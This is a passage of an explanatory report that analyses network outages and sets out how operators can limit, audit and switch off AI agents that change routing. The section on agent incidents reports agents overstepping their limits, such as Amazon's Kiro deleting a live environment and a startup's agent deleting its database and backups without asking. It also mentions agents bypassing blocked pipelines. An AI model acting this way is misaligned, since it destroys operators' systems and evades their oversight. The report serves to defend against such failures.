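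A second engineer would have had little reason to refuse this change, because the team followed a written procedure and Cloudflare had used the same off switch, known as a killswitch, to limit earlier incidents. But nobody had applied the killswitch to this type of rule before. A canary would almost certainly have caught the fault, because nearly every request to an affected site failed and automatic alerts went off within three minutes.

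*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, still defends killswitches because engineers need ways to change a system's behaviour when it does something unexpected. An operator who plans to stop a misbehaving AI agent with a killswitch should therefore test it in advance on every kind of task the agent performs.

Cloudflare was still working on gradual releases for settings when the second outage happened. It later said that Snapstone and the rest of that work would have prevented both outages. The claim is believable because both faults broke requests almost as soon as the bad settings arrived.

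### Nine deleted lines in Miami

The two Cloudflare outages of early 2026 did involve routing. In January, engineers wanted a router in Miami to stop announcing addresses belonging to the company's Bogotá data centre. The router's policies had a rule to announce internal routes if they were on a list of Bogotá addresses. Cloudflare's automation deleted the reference to that list from nine policies.

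The list was a condition, and without it the rule applied to all internal routes. The router therefore announced to its neighbours in Miami every IPv6 route (IPv6 is the newer of the internet's two address systems) that Cloudflare passes around inside its own network, including some learned from other companies.

Herdes and Strickx acknowledge that the edit "looks innocent at a glance". It entered the code repository 33 minutes before the automation ran, so a reviewer would have had time to read it, but would probably have approved it after seeing only nine deleted lines. A list of the routes that the router was about to start announcing would have been much more alarming.

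A validator could have produced that list. In Batfish's terms, the property to test is that the router never announces to an internet provider a route it learned from a peer. Cloudflare planned a similar but narrower check for empty or erroneous policy rules before a change goes out. It also planned to make its routers refuse to pass on routes from providers and peers. Neither idea required much foresight, because the company had had a very similar outage in 2020.

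The automation changed only one router, so the change was already a kind of canary, but no controller was set up to reverse it. The network team began investigating after 15 minutes, and an operator undid the change by hand after 25. Meanwhile, other networks sent so much misdirected traffic to Miami that the router discarded about 12 gigabits a second at the peak. For a BGP change, checking the announcements beforehand is much safer than a canary.

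### The empty value that withdrew 1,100 prefixes

Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces them over BGP. Staff used to remove these prefixes by hand when customers asked. Manual work so close to the live network is risky, so engineers wrote a task, as part of the Code Orange programme, to regularly find and delete prefixes awaiting removal.

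Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace the outage to the way the task requested its list of prefixes to delete. The task sent the filter "pending_delete" with an empty value. The server's code applied the filter only when a value was present, so it returned every customer prefix instead of just those awaiting deletion. The task then treated them all as prefixes to delete.

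The task started at 17:56 and withdrew about 1,100 prefixes before an engineer stopped it at 18:46. That was a quarter of the 4,306 customer prefixes that Cloudflare announced. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in another two and a half hours. Restoring the prefixes took much longer than stopping the task. Customers could re-announce many of them themselves, but for about 300 the task had also deleted the settings that connect a prefix to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine again. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours and 7 minutes.

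The new code had passed Cloudflare's review and testing. The tests focused on the steps a customer follows to manage a prefix and did not cover the task running by itself. The data in the test environment was also not realistic enough to reveal the fault.

This outage is the clearest case for all three restrictions. A person asked to approve more than 4,000 deletions would very likely have questioned the list. By default, octoDNS blocks any plan that would delete more than 30% of a zone's records. A similar limit on prefixes would have stopped the task before it removed anything, provided it applied to the whole list and not to each deletion separately. Under Smith and Palin's default of five actions an hour, the task would have withdrawn five prefixes before the engineer stopped it. Withdrawing ten prefixes first, then pausing to check whether they had lost traffic, would also have exposed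 the fault.

Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when prefixes disappear too quickly or too widely. The old manual process provided crude protection against such errors, because an employee handling one customer's request at a time is unlikely to remove a thousand other customers by accident. An operator who gives this work to an AI agent loses that protection too.

### A staged rollout that finished before the fault appeared

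Azure Front Door, Microsoft's service for carrying web traffic to its customers' applications, already had the protection against bad settings changes that Cloudflare lacked. Its pipeline, ConfigShield, sends a change to a few test sites and then in widening waves to more than 200 locations, continuing only while errors and delays stay within strict limits. When a rollout finishes, the pipeline saves the new settings as the "last known good" copy, which it uses for automatic rollback.

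On 29 October 2025 the pipeline did not catch a fault in time. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how a series of customer changes, handled by two different versions of the control plane, produced settings that could crash the servers. The servers loaded these settings, kept serving customers and reported success, so every health check passed. They crashed later, while clearing old settings from memory. By then the bad settings had reached the whole network and replaced the last known good copy.

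The disruption lasted nearly nine hours and affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites, according to InfoQ (2025). Much of the delay occurred because each server had to reload hundreds of thousands of settings from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

A staged rollout can catch a delayed fault only if its early stages last longer than the delay. Front Door used to aim for a complete rollout in 5 to 10 minutes. Suppose a change goes to 1%, 10%, 50% and then 100% of servers, with two minutes between stages, and its fault takes ten minutes to cause a crash. The change reaches every server after six minutes, four minutes before the first crash. With 15 minutes between stages, the first crash would come while only 1% of servers had the change.

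Microsoft lengthened the rollout to about 45 minutes and also changed its servers to expose faults sooner. Servers now finish processing new settings before they report success, and Tiwari and colleagues expect faults of this kind to show up within ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also announced a "Food Taster", a separate process on each server that loads new settings first and never handles customers' requests. If it crashes, the processes that serve customers never receive the settings. The longer rollout slows down customers who need to move traffic away from a failing data centre, and Microsoft planned to shorten it once the Food Taster was in place.

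Three weeks before this outage, the same pipeline had correctly blocked another set of faulty settings. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck settings by hand, bypassing the pipeline, and the faulty settings spread beyond the test sites. Availability fell most in Africa, by about 16%, and Europe, by about 6%. Microsoft now sends clean-up work through the same stages as other changes. An AI agent with an engineer's permissions could use such a bypass too, perhaps while trying to finish a task that the pipeline had blocked.

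A more recent Microsoft outage shows that how an update process judges whether a system is healthy matters as much as how long it waits. Azure's ExpressRoute gateways connect companies' own networks to Microsoft's cloud, and each has redundant copies so that one can restart while another carries the traffic. On 30 September 2026, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary pause on updates expired and many gateways began restarting at about the same time, which overloaded the software that supplies their settings. The update process counted a restarted copy as healthy before that copy had its routes back, and moved on to the next one. Some companies lost their connection because neither copy had any routes. After about 30 minutes, the gateways stopped waiting and loaded the last good settings they had stored locally, which restored the connections. In October 2025,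 by contrast, the pipeline had overwritten its last good copy with the faulty settings.

### A check that went out of date

The DNS system behind AWS's October 2025 outage also had a gate. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked that the plan was newer than the one in force. AWS explains how this check was correct when the Enactor made it and wrong by the time it mattered:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer and began applying it, but ran into unusual delays.
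2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The fast Enactor ran its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. That included the plan now in use.
5. The address lost all its servers, and the inconsistent records stopped every Enactor from applying another plan.

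Human approval would not have helped, since nothing suggests that either plan was faulty when the Planner wrote it. A canary would have done little, because the deletion removed every server address at once. A validator that repeated the age check just before writing would have stopped the old plan. One that refused to empty a main address or delete a plan in use would have blocked the deletion, a step later.

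AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the timing fault and add protections against wrong plans. Engineers restored the DNS records after just over two and a half hours, but the resulting failures in other AWS services did not end until more than 14 hours after the outage began.

### Facebook's audit tool

During routine maintenance in October 2021, someone ran a command meant to measure spare capacity on Facebook's backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook (2021) reports that its tool for auditing such commands should have stopped this one but failed because of a bug.

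An automatic safety rule then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers sit at smaller sites, and each site stops announcing its servers' addresses over BGP if it cannot reach the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But all the sites lost contact together, so they all stopped announcing, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook. A rule requiring a minimum number of sites to keep announcing would have kept Facebook's names working, but not its apps, which depended on the data centres.

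Engineers could not repair the network remotely because the main and backup connections were both down, and many of their tools relied on DNS. They had to travel to the data centres and get through physical security.

Communications of the ACM quotes Johnny Young, a former IBM security expert, who was alarmed that one audit tool could be a single point of failure. Facebook declined to tell the magazine more, so the public doesn't know what the bug was. Trying the command on one link first would probably have revealed the problem. Confirmed commit, with its undo timer, is designed for lost connections like this one, but it would have worked only if the command changed settings that the routers could restore.

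### Wrong inputs at a large cloud company

Individual reports cover only the outages that companies chose to describe in detail. Krentsel and colleagues instead used one large cloud company's internal reviews of every major outage in its wide-area network from 2019 to 2024. More than a third of those outages happened because the central controller received an incorrect traffic table or map of the links.

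In one of these outages, an update introduced a timing bug into the programs that map each region of the network. These programs collect link data from the routers, but some did not wait for every router to respond, so their maps left out working links. Another program joined the regional maps into a global one, which was missing about a third of the network's real capacity. The controller calculated the best possible paths for that map, found too little room for the traffic and slowed some of it down. Links that were in the map became congested.

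The controller used static checks, which compare an input with fixed rules, to confirm that the map was not empty and that no region was missing entirely. The map passed both checks. In another outage, a bug removed many routers from many metropolitan areas but not all of them from any, so it got past a rule that no area could lose all its routers. Operators told the researchers that they find such rules hard to maintain. Stricter rules could also reject a map that looks strange but is accurate, such as one produced during a natural disaster, when the controller needs it most.

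The update with the timing bug had gone to only some of the regional programs, but this did not contain the damage because a single controller used the combined map to choose paths for the whole network. Engineers could also have approved the controller's paths without noticing anything odd, since the paths were right for the map. A validator such as CrossCheck, which compares the map with readings taken directly from the routers, is much better suited to catching this kind of error. Krentsel and colleagues argue that it would have prevented the outages that involved wrong inputs, but that depends on someone acting on its warnings in time.

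### The outages compared

The last three columns of this table are judgements based on the reports. "Yes" means the restriction would probably have prevented the outage or kept it small.

| Outage | What made the change | Existing gate, and why it failed | Human approval | Validator | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command | The audit tool had a bug | Perhaps | Perhaps, if separate from the audit tool | Yes |
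| Large cloud network, 2019–2024 (missing capacity) | A controller with an incomplete map | Static checks looked only for empty maps and regions | Unlikely | Yes, with its own data | Unlikely |
| Azure, 9 October 2025 | Engineers cleaning up by hand | The pipeline blocked the settings, but the clean-up bypassed it | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes, without a bypass |
| AWS, October 2025 | Two automatic DNS programs | The age check was out of date | Unlikely | Yes | Unlikely |
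| Azure, 29 October 2025 | Customer changes processed by software | Health checks passed before the crash | Unlikely | Perhaps, by loading the settings in isolation | Only with longer stages |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A program that rebuilt a file every five minutes | No size check before the file went out | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Engineers using a killswitch | The gradual release system did not cover this change | Unlikely | Perhaps | Yes |
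| Cloudflare, 22 January 2026 | Routing automation | No check for overly broad rules | Perhaps, with predicted routes shown | Yes | Perhaps |
| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | A scheduled clean-up task | Review and tests did not cover the task running alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer is a clear "yes" for a validator in five of the nine outages and for a canary in five, though not the same five. One or the other would probably have helped in every case except the Azure outage of 29 October, where the canary needed longer stages. For human approval, the answer is a clear "yes" in only one outage, because in most cases the change looked harmless or software was making changes too often for anyone to review them.

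All of these verdicts are too favourable because they were made in hindsight. After an outage it is easy to name the check that was missing. Before November 2025, the limit of 200 features was one of a great many numbers in Cloudflare's software, and writing a check for every one would have been impractical. Cloudflare now has coding rules that AI reviewers enforce, and it says these rules would have led reviewers to reject the code that caused both 2025 outages. But the rules that match those two mistakes may have been written largely because of the outages.

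The sample is also biased. Every publicly reported outage got past whatever gates were in place, so the list cannot show how many bad changes the gates stopped. It also doesn't show how many good changes a stricter gate would have delayed. Operators write the reports themselves and have an interest in presenting faults as already fixed.

Some of these judgments depend less on hindsight than others. Cloudflare already released its software in stages before the 2025 outages, and could have done the same with settings without knowing what would go wrong. A cap on how much a program may delete in an hour is also a general precaution. A rule that an Enactor must repeat its age check just before writing is much more specific, and few people would have thought of it without knowing about the race between the two programs.

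Most of these changes were also removals. Engineers or programs were deleting an old DNS plan, switching off a testing tool, dropping a list of Bogotá addresses, clearing out prefixes or cleaning up stuck settings. Even the Azure crash of 29 October came when servers discarded old settings. Removing something that looks unused seems safer than adding something new, which may be why several of these changes got less scrutiny. Nine outages are too few to prove a pattern, but a low limit on deletions would be a small burden on an operator, and an AI agent asked to tidy up a network will make many deletions.

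### Outages linked to AI agents

No operator appears to have published a report that ties a routing outage to an AI agent. The best-known outage that journalists have linked to an agent happened inside AWS and did not involve routing. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed sources, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system the previous December. *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* (Landymore) summarises the account. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the disruption lasted 13 hours. The tool had the same permissions as the engineers who ran it, and its changes did not need a second person's approval. The Decoder reports that employees also described an incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

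Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one region, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) quotes a statement that the region was in mainland China and that Kiro asks for permission by default before it acts. Amazon argues that a person or any other tool with the same permissions could have caused the same problem, and denies that a second incident affected AWS.

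Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree mostly about whether to call Kiro's action or its permissions the cause. Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change, and the sources do not deny that the tool had permissions it should not have had. Amazon is right about the permissions, but that leaves open whether an engineer would have chosen to delete a live environment, and nobody has published what the engineer asked Kiro to do. Amazon later added safeguards, including a form of human approval: a colleague must now review any request for access to live systems.

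In April 2026, a similar incident hit a much smaller company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026) reports that an agent ran into a problem with login credentials, tried to fix it without asking, and deleted the company's main database in nine seconds. The founder says that the backups were also deleted and that the systems were down for more than 30 hours. This incident did not involve routing either, but an agent that tried to fix a route by deleting it could do comparable damage just as quickly.

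The closest precedent in routing predates today's AI agents. In June 2019, the network provider DQE Communications was using a BGP optimiser, a program that splits blocks of addresses into smaller ones to steer traffic. OpenNET's *Утечка BGP-маршрутов привела к массовому нарушению связности в интернете*, a summary of Cloudflare's report, describes how the smaller blocks leaked through one of DQE's customers to Verizon, which passed them on to the rest of the internet. Because routers prefer more specific routes, traffic for about 2,400 networks headed for a small provider that could not carry it. The optimiser worked as intended, and the harm came from missing filters in other companies' networks. Verizon would have stopped the leak at once if it had capped the number of routes it accepted from that customer. An AI agent that splits address blocks in the same way would depend on the same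 filters.

AI may have played a less direct role in recent outages. On 13 November 2026 a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights across the United States for nearly five hours. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that the FAA's head blamed a bad router installation combined with a flaw in a fibre line. According to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), a technician who did not know about the flaw went ahead despite trouble with the configuration. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Technicians had done this kind of work thousands of times, and it took place at a single remote site in Arkansas, yet MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that it destabilised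 17 of the 22 centres that direct air traffic between airports.

Nobody has blamed AI for that installation. But other companies had outages in the following days, and *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) cites experts who name AI as one background cause, along with old infrastructure. AI models now find security flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, so engineers make more urgent changes and have more chances to make a mistake. The article does not trace any particular outage to a rushed fix.

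The lack of a published case is weak evidence that agents are safe with routes. Omdia's survey suggests that some agents are already changing paths. Most small outages never get a public report, and a company that publishes one may list the cause as a permissions error, as Amazon did. The rule of three cannot help either, because no operator has published the number of changes that agents have made without harm.

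## How operators find automated changes that nobody approved

An operator can count the changes its AI agents make only if it knows which agents can make them. All four views of how far AI should go depend on that knowledge, because a check limits only the changes that pass through it. Suppose the operator of the two-region service puts a capacity check in front of its AI agent, but a forgotten script on an old server can still edit the same traffic split. The check will reject the agent's 20/80 proposal but won't stop the script from making the same change. Human approval, canaries and preset limits also miss changes that bypass them. Operators therefore also have to look for automated systems that can change routing and that nobody approved, or that somebody approved years ago for a network that has since changed.

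### How unapproved paths arise

Many unapproved automated changes come from ordinary scripts. Suppose that three years ago an engineer wrote a script that sends all traffic to West whenever East fails its health checks. The service received only 5,000 requests a second then, which West could carry. The engineer has left but the script still runs, and at today's traffic it would overload West. Unknown AI agents turn up in similar places. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit security organisation, 82% of organisations had discovered one in the past year, most often in internal automation or scripting environments.

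Other paths come from credentials that still work after they are no longer needed. Employees who build an agent often let it use their own login. Nudge Security, which tracks AI tools inside its customers' companies, warns that such an agent may keep its access when its creator changes roles, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). In a Delinea survey covered in Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended.

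Vendors can introduce automated changes through features that are on by default. HPE's Juniper Networks documents one in which Marvis restarts a branch router's internet port if the router cannot get an address from its provider. During the restart, the branch has to use another link, if it has one. The repair is probably sensible, but Marvis can make it without a decision from an operator who never opened that settings page. Juniper Networks also lists a Wi-Fi feature that customers cannot switch off.

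Defaults can differ even between closely related features. AWS's *About zonal autoshift* says customers must turn on the feature that lets AWS move their traffic out of a failing availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a region). But AWS's *Zonal shift for your Application Load Balancer* says AWS itself removes a load balancer's addresses in a zone from DNS when several infrastructure problems affect its services. A customer who has enabled neither zonal shift nor zonal autoshift may therefore still see traffic move.

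An agent can also gain write access through a tool server, a program that offers it tools through a standard such as MCP. The server logs in to the network with its own account. If that account has write access, so does every agent connected to the server, including one the operator approved only for reading dashboards.

Emergency access is also easy to forget, because engineers raise someone's permissions in a hurry during an outage and nobody treats revoking them as urgent afterwards.

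### A review, step by step

The usual remedy is a periodic review that draws on several controls in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for federal systems. CM-3 requires organisations to approve, document and monitor configuration changes, and CM-5 requires them to restrict who can make changes. AC-2 requires regular account reviews, with an optional addition that has the system automatically remove or disable emergency accounts after a set time. In a newer paper on AI agents, covered in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, NIST warns that shared credentials, static tokens and overly broad access would bring back weaknesses that security specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate.

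Applied to routing, a review can go like this:

1. List every identity that can write routing state.
2. List every identity that did write it since the last review.
3. Subtract the approved identities from both lists.
4. Match each live change to a change record.
5. Compare the live network with the source of truth.
6. Withdraw or register whatever is left.
7. Test the off switch.

An identity here is any account, key or role that a person or program uses to log in. Routing state includes traffic weights, DNS records, router settings, the source of truth and the scripts in the deployment pipeline.

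Suppose the company behind the two-region service does this every 90 days. Its register of approved identities has two entries, the deployment tool and the on-call engineer. The review finds six:

| Identity | On the "can write" list | Changes in 90 days | On the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tool | Yes | 212 | Yes |
| On-call engineer | Yes | 31 | Yes |
| Old failover script | Yes | 0 | No |
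| Emergency account from an outage in March | Yes | 0 | No |
| AI agent's tool server | Yes | 4 | No |
| Vendor's automatic port restart | No | 6 | No |

If *W* is the set of identities that can write, *D* the set that did, and *A* the approved set, the operator needs both

$$W \setminus A \qquad \text{and} \qquad D \setminus A$$

where the backslash means "remove everything that is also in". *W* without *A* leaves the script, the emergency account and the tool server. *D* without *A* leaves the tool server and the port restart.

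The logs don't show that the script can move traffic because East has not failed in those 90 days. They don't show the emergency account because nobody has used it. A review based only on logs would therefore miss the script, which is probably the most dangerous path in the table. The "can write" list includes the script because it records permissions whether or not anyone has used them.

The port restart is missing from the "can write" list because the vendor's software does not use an account in the operator's permission system. It appears only in the routers' logs. When an identity has written to the network but is not on the "can write" list, either someone has since removed its permission or the list is incomplete, and the operator should find out which.

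Filtering out changes made by approved identities misses any unapproved changes those identities make, so the operator also checks each change for a matching approval. All 212 changes from the deployment tool carry the number of an approved proposal. Of the engineer's 31 changes, 22 match a ticket and nine do not. Those nine came from a rented cloud server between two and four in the morning, in bursts a few seconds apart. The engineer had built an agent and given it their own login. Nudge Security's report points out that in such cases the logs name the employee and not the agent. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, more than two thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

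The comparison with the source of truth finds drift in two places. The live split is 55/45 instead of 60/40, which the tool server's four changes explain. One branch router also has a hand-typed route to the payment service that the logs don't explain, so someone probably added it more than 90 days ago. Drift checks miss an agent's unapproved edit to the source of truth, because the pipeline deploys the edit and the live configuration then matches. Only the missing change record reveals such an edit.

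The operator then decides what to keep. It makes the tool server's account read-only and gives the engineer's agent its own account, which can only submit proposals. It keeps the port restart, which repairs a link faster than a person could, and enters it in the register with a named owner. It disables the script and the emergency account for a few weeks before deleting them, in case something still depends on them, because several of the outages at Cloudflare and Microsoft began when someone removed something that seemed safe to remove. It also checks whether 55/45 was helping customers before it restores 60/40.

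The last step is to switch off an approved agent while it is working. The operator withdraws the agent's permission, has it attempt a harmless change to a test service, and times how long the network keeps accepting its changes. Withdrawing a password may not be enough, because some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need longer to end its session, according to Help Net Security's report on the Delinea survey. An agent that moves 5 points of traffic a minute takes eight minutes to get from 60/40 to 20/80, so an off switch that takes an hour would act too late to stop the shift. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed 306 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* and found that only 26% could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes.

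The test should also cover changes that the agent has already submitted, because a pipeline may apply them after the agent has stopped. Smith and Palin require several independent ways to intervene, including a full stop and a pause that halts repairs but leaves monitoring on. The stop command may never arrive if it travels over the network that the agent is damaging.

### Evidence in each part of the network

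How easily an operator can fill in such a table depends on where the path is set.

In a service mesh that runs on Kubernetes, the traffic split is an object with a record of which program last set each field and when. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* calls this record managed fields. The usual command for viewing an object hides it unless the engineer adds an option. The record is a quick way to find out which program set a split to 55/45, but it is weak evidence because programs choose their own names or, for ordinary updates, Kubernetes infers one from the label a program sends about itself. An agent that uses Server-Side Apply through the standard command-line tool appears as "kubectl", as an engineer would. For custom types of object, including Istio's traffic rules, Kubernetes by default treats a list as a single unit with one owner, so the record may not distinguish the program that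 set the weights from one that edited another route in the list.

The audit log is stronger evidence because it records the account that made the request. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, it can also record what the account did, when and from where, but the server logs nothing until an administrator supplies a policy file. The file also sets the level of detail. At the "metadata" level, the log shows that an account edited the split but not the new weights, which the "request" level includes. When the server sends events to a remote system, it batches them by default and drops events if its buffer of 10,000 overflows. A reviewer should check the counter of dropped events before taking a lack of entries to mean that nothing changed. For the "can write" list, the operator reads Kubernetes' access rules, which specify the accounts that may edit each type of object.

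AWS's CloudTrail service logs every change to DNS records in Route 53, including the identity that made it, the time, the source address and the new records. In AWS's sample entry, a user named smithj creates two records with the comment "Adding subdomains". An operator could have its deployment tool put the proposal number in the comment field, and a short program could then match changes to approvals.

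This log shows only recent events unless the operator has set up a "trail" to store them, so a yearly review without one would miss most of the year. The console shows Route 53 events only when the user selects the US East (N. Virginia) region, so an engineer in Frankfurt who looks under the local region could wrongly conclude that nothing changed. The sample entry also carries a note not to use it to reconstruct a zone, so a drift check has to read the live records.

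AWS can also work out part of the "can write" list. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes a tool that compares what each identity may do with what it has done, and flags roles, keys, passwords and permissions unused for a number of days the operator chooses. If the old failover script still uses its key every minute to read health checks, the key counts as active, but the tool may flag the script's unused permission to change records. The tool skips the special roles that AWS's own services use, and it can't show whether anyone approved an identity that writes every day. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes the same analysis as part of a broader security product.

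CloudTrail also records edits to load balancers, but balancers move traffic on their own as well. According to AWS, they automatically look for machines that are behaving abnormally in any web-traffic group with at least three healthy machines, and a separate function sends those machines less traffic. AWS's *AnomalyDetection* documents a field that shows whether that function is currently moving traffic away from a machine. Operators can only check what it did earlier if they saved the field's value at the time.

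In an SD-WAN, the evidence of unapproved automated changes is in the controller's log of administrators' actions and its list of roles. The operator needs a list of every role that can activate a policy and of the keys that let other software use those roles. The controller's log may leave out a route that someone typed directly into a branch router, so the operator should also compare each router's configuration with the policy it is meant to have. Vendors can add automatic features in a software update, so it makes sense to check which features are on after each update.

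The best evidence of unapproved BGP changes comes from outside the operator's network. Public route collectors, such as those run by Europe's internet registry, receive announcements from many networks and publish them. An operator can compare these every few minutes with the list of addresses it means to announce. This works even if the operator's own logs are incomplete or an intruder has edited them, and it reveals other networks that announce the operator's addresses by mistake. The comparison doesn't show which account made a change, and it may miss a bad announcement that reaches only a few neighbours. Changes that stay inside the network, such as a new OSPF link cost, usually don't appear in the collectors' data.

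### Approved automations that work against each other

Approved programs on a register can still do harm together, as the two DNS programs did in AWS's October 2025 outage. In *Looking Ahead*, an analysis for ThousandEyes, Hicks groups that outage with Azure's and Cloudflare's of late 2025 and argues that every component in them worked as designed. That overstates the case, since by Hicks's own account the Azure outage involved a hidden bug. None of the three involved an AI agent, but Hicks expects agents to make such failures more common because companies are giving them broader authority over shared infrastructure, where many of them act at once and far faster than people.

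Two agents may have conflicting goals. Suppose one keeps pages fast and the other keeps costs down. The first detects that East is slow and moves 5 percentage points of traffic to West. The second detects that West is more expensive and moves the 5 points back. If each acts every ten minutes, they make 288 changes a day and solve neither problem. Every change is small, logged and within its agent's limits, so a review that checks each identity separately would find no fault.

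Agents can also amplify each other's decisions. Suppose a traffic agent moves load away from East, whose slowness comes from a fault in its database, and a capacity agent removes machines so that East stays 75% busy. The traffic agent moves 5 points at a time and stops when West is full:

| Split (East/West) | East's load (requests a second) | East's capacity after trimming | Capacity of both regions |
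|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| 50/50 | 5,000 | 6,667 | 12,667 |
| 40/60 | 4,000 | 5,333 | 11,333 |

Both agents have kept to their rules, but East is still slow. If traffic rose to 12,000 requests a second, it would now overload the two regions, although they could have handled that much that morning.

Hicks also worries that an agent cannot easily tell whether someone made a change on purpose. This problem already occurs with programs that correct drift. For example, an engineer might move the split to 45/55 by hand during a slowdown, and five minutes later the program finds a mismatch with the source of truth and restores 60/40. An operator can avoid this by having the program raise an alert instead, or by letting engineers place a hold on a setting for a few hours.

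To find such conflicts, a reviewer should sort the changes by setting as well as by identity, and look for settings with more than one writer or with values that keep reverting. Error messages don't reliably reveal these conflicts. Kubernetes returns a conflict error when a program tries to apply a different value to a field that another program manages, but the program can force the change, and the Kubernetes documentation recommends that controllers always do so for objects they own. Ordinary updates never trigger this error, so the two agents could keep overwriting each other without one.

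The simplest fix is to give each setting one owner and make other programs send requests to that owner. That would stop the 288 changes but not the shrinking of East, where each agent has its own setting. There, the capacity agent needs a minimum below which it may not cut. Hicks recommends designing how agents coordinate from the start and recording their decisions as well as the outcomes. ThousandEyes sells monitoring, but the advice is sound, because a log that contains only new weights would not explain why they keep changing. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes the same need among telecom operators, who have to decide how much autonomy to give an agent if they cannot prove what it did and why.

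### How many organisations know which agents they have

Several surveys from 2026 asked companies whether they could list their AI agents. None of the results are specific to routing, and companies that sell tools for controlling agents or securing data paid for all the surveys. Strata commissioned the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), and AvePoint commissioned Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026).

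| Survey | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Strata | 21% keep a real-time register of their agents, and 28% can reliably trace agents' actions in every environment |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 418 responses | Token Security | 82% found an unknown agent in the past year, and 21% have a formal process for retiring agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 228 responses | Aembit | More than two thirds cannot clearly tell agents' actions from people's |
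| Okta, 306 responses | Okta | 47% are confident that they can identify all their agents |
| Osterman Research | AvePoint | 21.1% cannot account for unsanctioned agent activity |

The survey results depend heavily on what was asked. Only 21% have a real-time register, but another 32% have one that is not updated in real time, so about half have some kind of list. Osterman's figure seems to imply that nearly four in five can account for unsanctioned agents. Okta measured confidence, which can be misplaced. In the Token Security survey, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility and 82% had found an unknown agent, so at least half must have done both. The Cloud Security Alliance treats this as a contradiction. It may partly be one, but companies that search hard for agents also find more of them and have better grounds for confidence. Token Security and Aembit also helped write the questions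 in the surveys they paid for.

Software that looks for agents also has gaps. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that companies' inventories of laptop software list installed products but don't show whether anyone uses them, and they miss agents that have no installer. Microsoft's security software identifies some agents by their running processes, a method that would miss any agent not running at the time.

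Finding unknown agents is easier for a network operator than for a company that wants to find every agent it has, because paths can be set in only a limited number of places. Each of those places has a list of identities that can write to it. An unknown agent with its own key will be on that list, even if nobody recognises the name. An agent that uses an engineer's login will not be listed separately, so it helps to give every program its own account before the first review.

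### How often to review

NIST's catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to review accounts, and Smith and Palin recommend reviewing their rules once a year. If unapproved paths appear at random times, each exists for half the review interval on average before a review finds it, which is six months with yearly reviews and about 45 days with quarterly ones. An engineer's departure, an outage in which people received emergency access, or a new tool server also warrants a separate check. Once a register exists, a program can compare the existing paths against it every night, and people need to check only the differences.

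Continuous detection shortens the delay further. AWS gives instructions for a rule that sends an email whenever someone changes a Route 53 record. An email for each of the invented company's 253 changes in 90 days would mean almost three a day, nearly all about harmless changes, and engineers would soon stop reading them. Alerting only on changes without an approval record would have produced 19 emails (four for the tool server's changes, six for port restarts and nine for changes by the engineer's agent), or about one every five days.

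Alerts matter most for fast mistakes. Cloudflare's clean-up task withdrew about 1,100 prefixes in 50 minutes, and a quarterly review would not have caught it in time. But when an agent last exceeded its intended access, fewer than one in five organisations in the Delinea survey detected it as it happened, and many respondents reported delays of a day or longer. During a one-day delay, an agent that changes a route every ten minutes would make 144 changes.

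*AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that regularly compares the AI systems in a company's monitoring data with the company's register of AI systems. When it finds an unregistered system, it adds an entry marked as pending and asks an administrator to review it. It also records every run, including those that find nothing, so that an auditor can tell a month with no new systems from one when the scanner was broken. But it finds only systems that send monitoring data to the places it checks, and a failover script on an old server would probably send none.

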